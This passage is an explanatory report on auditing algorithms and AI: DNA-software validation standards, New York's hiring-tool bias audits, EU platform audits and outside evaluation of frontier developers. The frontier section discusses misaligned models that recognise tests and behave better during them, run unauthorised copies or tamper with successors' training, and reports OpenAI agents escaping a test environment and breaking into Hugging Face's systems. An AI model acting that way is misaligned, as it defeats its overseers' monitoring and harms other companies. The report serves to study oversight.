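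| ASB 018 | What a laboratory can do and still comply | A stricter requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and similar measures | Report error rates without judging them | State beforehand which results would be unacceptable, then say whether the software passed |
| "Consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Observe whether the ratio goes up or down | Measure error rates using the estimates of the laboratory's own analysts |
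| Test the range of samples intended for casework | Never say what that range is | Write down the range first |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test very few samples | Justify the number of samples |
| Determine "limitations" | Advise analysts to be careful | List the types of sample for which the laboratory will not use the software |

The study does not show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any trial. About 100 laboratories have probably written such reports, so the five may not be representative, and three of them predate the standard. An official assessor might also read the requirements more strictly. Two of the study's authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. But the standard's wording is public, and anyone can check that it doesn't require a laboratory to define a failure.

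### How detailed should a standard be?

Detailed requirements are easier to enforce. Two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion about whether an impact ratio is above 0.8, but they could easily disagree about whether a company has "considered" fairness. Detail also makes it harder for a company to comply by writing a document and changing nothing else.

The main argument against detailed standards is that they can lock auditors into immature methods. Auditors of hiring software still use the four-fifths rule of 1978 despite its limits, and methods for testing language models change much faster. A standard that required the best tool of 2025 might already be out of date. Detailed standards also take time to agree on, as the European delay shows.

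Vague standards can also keep practice from improving. The three DNA reports written before ASB 018 could pass it unchanged, so the standard gave courts a new reason to trust laboratories without giving the laboratories any reason to improve. AIUC tries to avoid this problem by updating AIUC-1 every quarter, but certificates from different quarters may reflect different requirements.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the standard should prescribe the steps strictly but let laboratories set the numbers. A laboratory could choose its own acceptable error rate, as long as it chose before testing and published the choice. They also want defence lawyers and other outsiders to help write the standard, because the laboratories that use it have an interest in keeping it flexible.

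This compromise works only if someone can challenge a lenient choice. In a criminal trial, a defence lawyer can ask why the laboratory accepted a false negative rate of 16%. Ana cannot challenge a lenient limit that her bank's vendor sets in a private document, so the case for a fixed minimum is stronger for credit models than for DNA software.

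## What has happened where the law requires audits?

Two laws have required audits for long enough to have a track record. The City of New York has enforced its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), on automated hiring tools, since July 2023. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines have published yearly audits since late 2024. New York's law prescribes a short calculation, but employers judge for themselves whether they need to do it. Under the DSA, the EU decides which companies need an audit, and auditors decide much of its content.

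### What New York requires

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers jobs at offices in the city and remote jobs attached to those offices. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit's results on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice.

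The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Groups can be equal on this measure and still differ greatly among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25.

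The figures normally come from real applications, which may include applications to other employers that use the same tool. If there are too few, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They are not allowed to guess anyone's race or sex, so applicants who left those questions blank are left out of the calculation.

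Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to check for discrimination by age or disability, or to check whether the tool picks good employees. It also sets no pass mark. In a hypothetical example from the city's rules, a program scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the program without breaking the law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

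### Who decides that a tool is covered

The law applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on a program's score, 40% on a recruiter's opinion and 20% on experience. It needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh every other factor. A competitor that uses the same program but weights the score at 50% needs one. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell the city.

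Employers also have a reason to consider themselves exempt. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the fines for ignoring Local Law 144 total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample over-represents professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

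Researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. If the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer might not use such a tool, might consider itself exempt, or might have hidden the audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

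Some missing audits may be a sign that the law is working. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that did the same.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Employers may have withheld the worst results. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

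### What the published audits contain

In a longer search for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports from 31 organisations over about 18 months. The reports contained 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

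In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the Cornell study than it seems to, because one audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and is counted if any of them is low. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

Many of the audits had basic faults:

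- **Invented data.** About 16% of the reports used test data. In some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in others every group had the same selection rate.
- **Pooled data.** Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several employers appeared to have published results from the same underlying analysis.
- **Wrong calculations.** In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. That is impossible under the city's definition, which divides by the highest group's rate.
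- **Missing details.** In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

A more serious problem is that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The city's own model audit shows how much this can matter. In it, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 52% of white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. But the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If they were all Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants would lie between these two extremes:

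lowest: 170 ÷ (390 + 250) = 27%

highest: (170 + 250) ÷ (390 + 250) = 66%

The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably did not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

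### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers had published the results.

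The 32 companies came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers with published audits, so the count of 17 covers only employers that had at least tried to comply.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline by calling with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, applicants would struggle to complain about software they do not know an employer is using.

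The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, nevertheless expect stricter enforcement.

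The main requirements were still the same in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's audit law but requires notices and not audits. Employers there can still offer evidence of bias testing if accused of discrimination.

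### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under the DSA, the European Commission, rather than the companies themselves, designates which platforms and search engines are large enough to be covered. Companies can challenge a designation in court. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that Amazon and Zalando both lost their challenges and have appealed. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra obligations that designation brings, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

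Article 37 requires each designated service to be audited at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the company must also check that the auditor is capable and independent. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, excludes auditors who have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit.

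When auditors assess compliance, they must reach "a reasonable level of assurance". *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) discusses this phrase, which accountants use for a high but not absolute level of confidence, as when they sign a company's accounts. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that any opinion short of "positive" must come with recommendations and a deadline. The company then publishes the audit, without confidential material, and its response to the recommendations.

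### What the auditors concluded

The overall opinions look severe. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 audits from the second round, 19 of which ended in a negative opinion, compared with 16 of 19 in the first round. KPMG itself audits some of the platforms covered.

The opinions on individual obligations are much more favorable than the overall opinions, because one negative finding usually makes the overall opinion negative. In the second round, 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% in the first. These percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, which can make a platform's record look better.

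The results varied greatly between obligations.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess "systemic risks" | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take reasonable measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Promptly tell people what happened to their report of illegal content, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

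Auditors gave clear answers where the law is specific. They can check, for example, whether a platform keeps its documents or whether a notification went out. The obligations on systemic risks are much vaguer, and nobody has settled how much a platform must do to meet them. On these, auditors mostly gave either a positive opinion with comments or no opinion.

### Obligations without benchmarks

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes how auditors dealt with vague obligations. In its audit of Facebook, the accountancy firm EY used the text of the law verbatim as its test and, where it could, added Meta's own definitions of the unclear words. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

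Meta helped to set the standard for its own audit. The law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the person for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which the auditor, EY, called any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

Auditors also avoided judging the platforms' algorithms. EY inspected some of YouTube's code and documents but declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithms. For systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had followed a procedure, without assessing whether it had found the right risks.

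The auditors' caution is understandable, since accountants are not judges. Holznagel replies that auditors cannot assess compliance with a law without interpreting it, and that some disagreement between them would help settle what the law means. That seems right, as long as auditors publish their interpretations so that the Commission can correct them.

FTI Consulting's audit of X showed that a stricter approach was possible. For example, the firm used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were written in clear language. It also found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X was the only platform in the first round to receive negative opinions on its handling of these risks, perhaps partly because it complied less well than the others.

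### Did the audits match the Commission's findings?

Auditors usually gave no opinion that could be compared with the Commission's. Several large accountancy firms follow guidance from an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors in many cases not to judge obligations that the Commission is already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions of the law in its Facebook audit for this reason. The auditors argue that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this exception in Article 37, and the auditors reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

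FTI ignored the guidance and judged X's compliance with obligations that the Commission was investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X then refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission might disagree with them, and that it later hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to the industry group and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

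BDO's audit of X covered August 2024 to June 2025. It gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. Shortly after the audit came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The audit did not contradict the Commission, but only because BDO had reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation. The fine does not show whether FTI was right about systemic risks, because the Commission was still investigating those.

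AliExpress is a similar case. In the first round, its auditor gave no opinion on how the platform handled systemic risks. The European Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In November 2026 the Commission also announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law (European Commission, 2026).

Platforms have begun publishing a third round of audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the auditor FTI found, for the second year in a row, that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would create privacy risks and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but auditors cannot force platforms to change.

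### Are the auditors or the laws to blame?

The two laws differ in ways that affect what an auditor can achieve.

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU, Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | One hiring tool's results by sex and race | A platform's compliance with all its obligations under the Act |
| Who decides coverage | In practice, the employer | The Commission, subject to the courts |
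| Required result | None | Compliance with the law, which is often vague |
| Who hires the auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
| What the public can read | A summary on the employer's website | The audit and the platform's response, without confidential material |
| Who enforces it | A city department, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day | The Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

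Most of New York's failures come from how the law was written. Better auditors would not help if an employer decides it doesn't need an audit, and they could not make an employer act on a bad result. The comparison with the median and the missing applicants also result from the rules. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit every audit to a public register. That would make audits easier to find, but the city would also need to make employers declare which software they use and how they use it.

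The auditors are partly to blame, since no rule required them to test a hiring tool on random scores or publish an impossible ratio. Weak enforcement made matters worse, because the city could have noticed missing dates by reading the audits.

Auditors are more to blame in the EU, where the law gives them access to all relevant data and requires them to judge compliance. FTI and the large accountancy firms worked under the same law, but only FTI was willing to judge compliance with obligations that were under investigation. The law's drafting was also partly to blame, because it allowed X to replace a critical auditor with one that was likely to say less. The Commission could reduce the problem by telling auditors whether they may skip obligations under investigation, but it had not done so when Albert wrote in December 2025.

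## How are the developers of the most capable models audited?

Auditors of hiring tools and online platforms mostly examine things that have already happened, such as which applicants got an interview. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, claim that their models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting against their developers' wishes. Auditors can't test this claim by counting past catastrophes, so they have to decide whether the company's argument is sound and whether the evidence for each step is true.

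### What a developer asks the auditor to believe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how many steps such an argument can have. One chapter deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model working inside an AI company might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Anthropic makes eight claims to show that the risk is low, and five of them illustrate how much an auditor would have to examine.

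| Anthropic's claim | What an auditor would have to find out |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed | Whether the tests brought out everything the models can do |
| The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm | Whether staff recorded every incident and judged its severity fairly |
| Severe misalignment that runs through a whole model without anyone noticing is "very unlikely" | How Anthropic trained the models, and whether its tests would have exposed the problem |
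| Safeguards are likely to limit the harm from known misalignment, and from hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations | Whether the monitoring covers all internal use, and what staff do when it raises an alarm |
| Anthropic has considered the right threats | Whether it has overlooked a plausible route to catastrophe |

Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. From each reason alone, it concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if no single problem would undermine several of them. But Anthropic presumably trusts its earlier models partly because they did well in similar tests, so a model that recognised tests and behaved better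 during them could undermine two of the four reasons at once. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Other safeguards depend on the company's staff and systems. Anthropic relies on human code review, software that monitors its models' behavior, and security to prevent theft of the model weights. It considers these safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if a model were misaligned throughout. An auditor who tested only the model could not tell whether any of them worked.

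### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing whole companies. Auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best available, but not firms that only build products on other companies' models. It concentrates on models whose weights are secret.

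The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse**, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal or making harmful errors.
- **Weak information security**, which could let someone steal a model or its users' data.
- **Social effects**, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the organisation because a model can do harm without reaching the public, and a sound model can still be part of a badly run system. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system. The Boeing crashes are an example from another industry.

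These audits can differ greatly in depth, so the proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Who should use it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | All frontier developers, as a starting point; it matches the best practice of January 2026 |
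| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, takes less of what the company says on trust, and looks at risks across the company | The leading developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted while examining the full range of systems, processes and risks | Nobody yet, because the methods are not ready |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet, because the methods are not ready |

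Suppose two auditors both report that a company's monitoring works. One read a list of alarms that the company had prepared, and the other chose which days' records to inspect. The second finding deserves more confidence, and outsiders could see this if each audit's assurance level were published. Even the second auditor might not notice if the company had deleted records beforehand. No audit possible today reaches a level that rules out a determined attempt to deceive the auditor.

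An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would track the rest continuously. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would read the full version.

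The main evidence that such audits would help comes from government testing. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. That supports letting outsiders test models early, but it is little evidence that auditing governance or security would help. The proposal also needs standards that have not yet been worked out in much detail. Without them, an auditor can only hold a company to its own promises, much as Facebook's auditors used Meta's definitions.

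Some of the 48 people who contributed to the proposal work for organisations that would benefit from it, including METR, Apollo Research and the insurance start-up AIUC. They contributed as individuals, and not all of them endorse everything in it.

### METR reads Anthropic's case

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to putting these ideas into practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, from which the companies could withhold non-public facts. It designed the exercise to recur at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

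METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports. In a March review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the model and non-public evidence from Anthropic.

In May, METR (2026) considered a different danger, that a model could cause a catastrophe by carrying out research and development by itself. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models, citing a survey on how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also saw a gap in the wider argument, since AI could considerably speed up AI research before automating it completely.

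METR accepted the conclusion but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the misalignment chapter of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that training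 had made them trustworthy or that safeguards would stop them.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

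METR agreed mainly because the model's capabilities were limited. That reason will be the first to stop applying, because developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. A verdict based mainly on safeguards might have held for the next model too. Instead, someone will have to make the judgement again for every substantial improvement.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions during the company's checks. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms. But the power to veto casts doubt even on favourable reviews, because a company could block a critical one without the public learning that it existed.

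### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows what happens when access is limited during an emergency. In 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and the research organisation Redwood investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation, and it worked under tight restrictions:

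- Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices.
- They could investigate only seven questions, which they had agreed with OpenAI beforehand.
- They could not query the main model involved in the breach.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

The ban on queries was probably the most damaging restriction for a technical investigation. Logs can show what an agent did, but to find out why, an investigator would want to put the model in a similar situation and change one detail at a time. Without that, competing explanations can fit the same logs. The fixed list of questions was also a problem, because an investigation's most important discovery is often something nobody knew to ask about.

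The investigators still learned a good deal. OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with theirs in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He found that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what was already public and had reflected little on its decisions or its safety culture. He considered the outsiders' account far more revealing and more alarming. That is one reader's judgement, but it suggests that even three people with six days can add something a company will not volunteer.

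An investigation after a breach is also narrower than an audit. The investigators knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where to look, while an auditor arriving a month before the breach would have had to find the weakness among everything else the company was doing.

### Moving into the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12.

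The pledges came when companies could refuse outside tests. That same month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

The two companies also negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised publication of key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies nevertheless sought significant control because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would protect secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from comparing companies' practices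 directly, which Brundage and colleagues count among the main benefits of outside audits.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI for Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
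|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and researchers, depending on the question |
| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
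| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's staff have the broader access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the practical arrangements, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises the lack of a veto, which is a clear improvement on the October review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. It hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems about as well as it does.

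OpenAI gives each assessor a defined task. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can choose its own priorities within the run, and will see versions of the model from different stages of training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. The fourth organisation is Transluce.

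Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The role does resemble consultancy more than auditing, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI, the company being audited.

Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against misunderstandings, and an honest company would confirm most things. But auditors often learn from interviews that a documented safeguard isn't used in practice, and this rule lets the company keep such a finding from the public unless Apollo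 can establish it in another way.

### When the evidence is secret

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

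METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It therefore published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. A second opinion would have been most useful there, but outsiders could not see the evidence and had to rely on METR's judgement.

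In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with the company on a more specific point. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. It reached this view after reading a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

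Whether a company has crossed its own threshold depends on facts about its internal work, and a company under commercial pressure has an interest in finding that it has not. This is a good argument for giving auditors deep access. Someone who can see the evidence and has no stake in the answer can disagree in public, even when the evidence has to stay private.

### Too close to judge?

Critics fear that embedded evaluators may be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the organisation they are supposed to watch. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, is among those who see this danger.

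Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes three objections, all aimed at METR's arrangement.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify people with such ties. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them.

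Gyges considers METR too small for the job. Six people may be enough to investigate a few questions well, but they cannot follow everything that happens in a large company.

The strongest objection is that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. This would still be true if METR had a thousand staff and no ties to the industry. An AI company that has invited its evaluators can end the arrangement or decline to renew it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Evaluators who value their access therefore have a reason to avoid offending the company.

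Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators see too little to be useful. They have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, which is too late for risks that arise while staff use an unreleased model inside the company. Such tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach began much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

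Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in making it. But METR's experience supports the main point. The October reviewers became more worried about Anthropic's monitoring only after reading non-public material.

Critics of embedding have shown that embedded evaluators may lack independence, while its defenders have shown that independent outsiders may lack evidence, so the two sides are mostly addressing different problems. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to many outsiders who see less but are freer to criticise. Using both would help, because outsiders could test whether the insiders' conclusions fit the behaviour of the released model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, adds that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well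 as access.

Anthropic's other partnership, with Accenture, raises the question of independence more sharply. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic also says that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

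### From disclosure to compulsory audits

All of the arrangements so far are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits will always cost something, which puts careful developers that submit to them at a disadvantage to less cautious rivals that don't. Laws can remove that disadvantage, but the first American laws on frontier developers focused on disclosure.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

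Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, relies mainly on companies to describe their own conduct. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, exposed a weakness in this approach. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach did not trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53, because the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

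Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, the first US law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Suppose a company's published framework promises that staff will review every alarm from its monitoring system within a day. Under a disclosure law like SB 53, the public learns of the promise, and a regulator may learn of a failure if it leads to a serious incident or an employee reports it. An independent auditor can ask for the alarms and check how long the reviews took, before anything has gone wrong.

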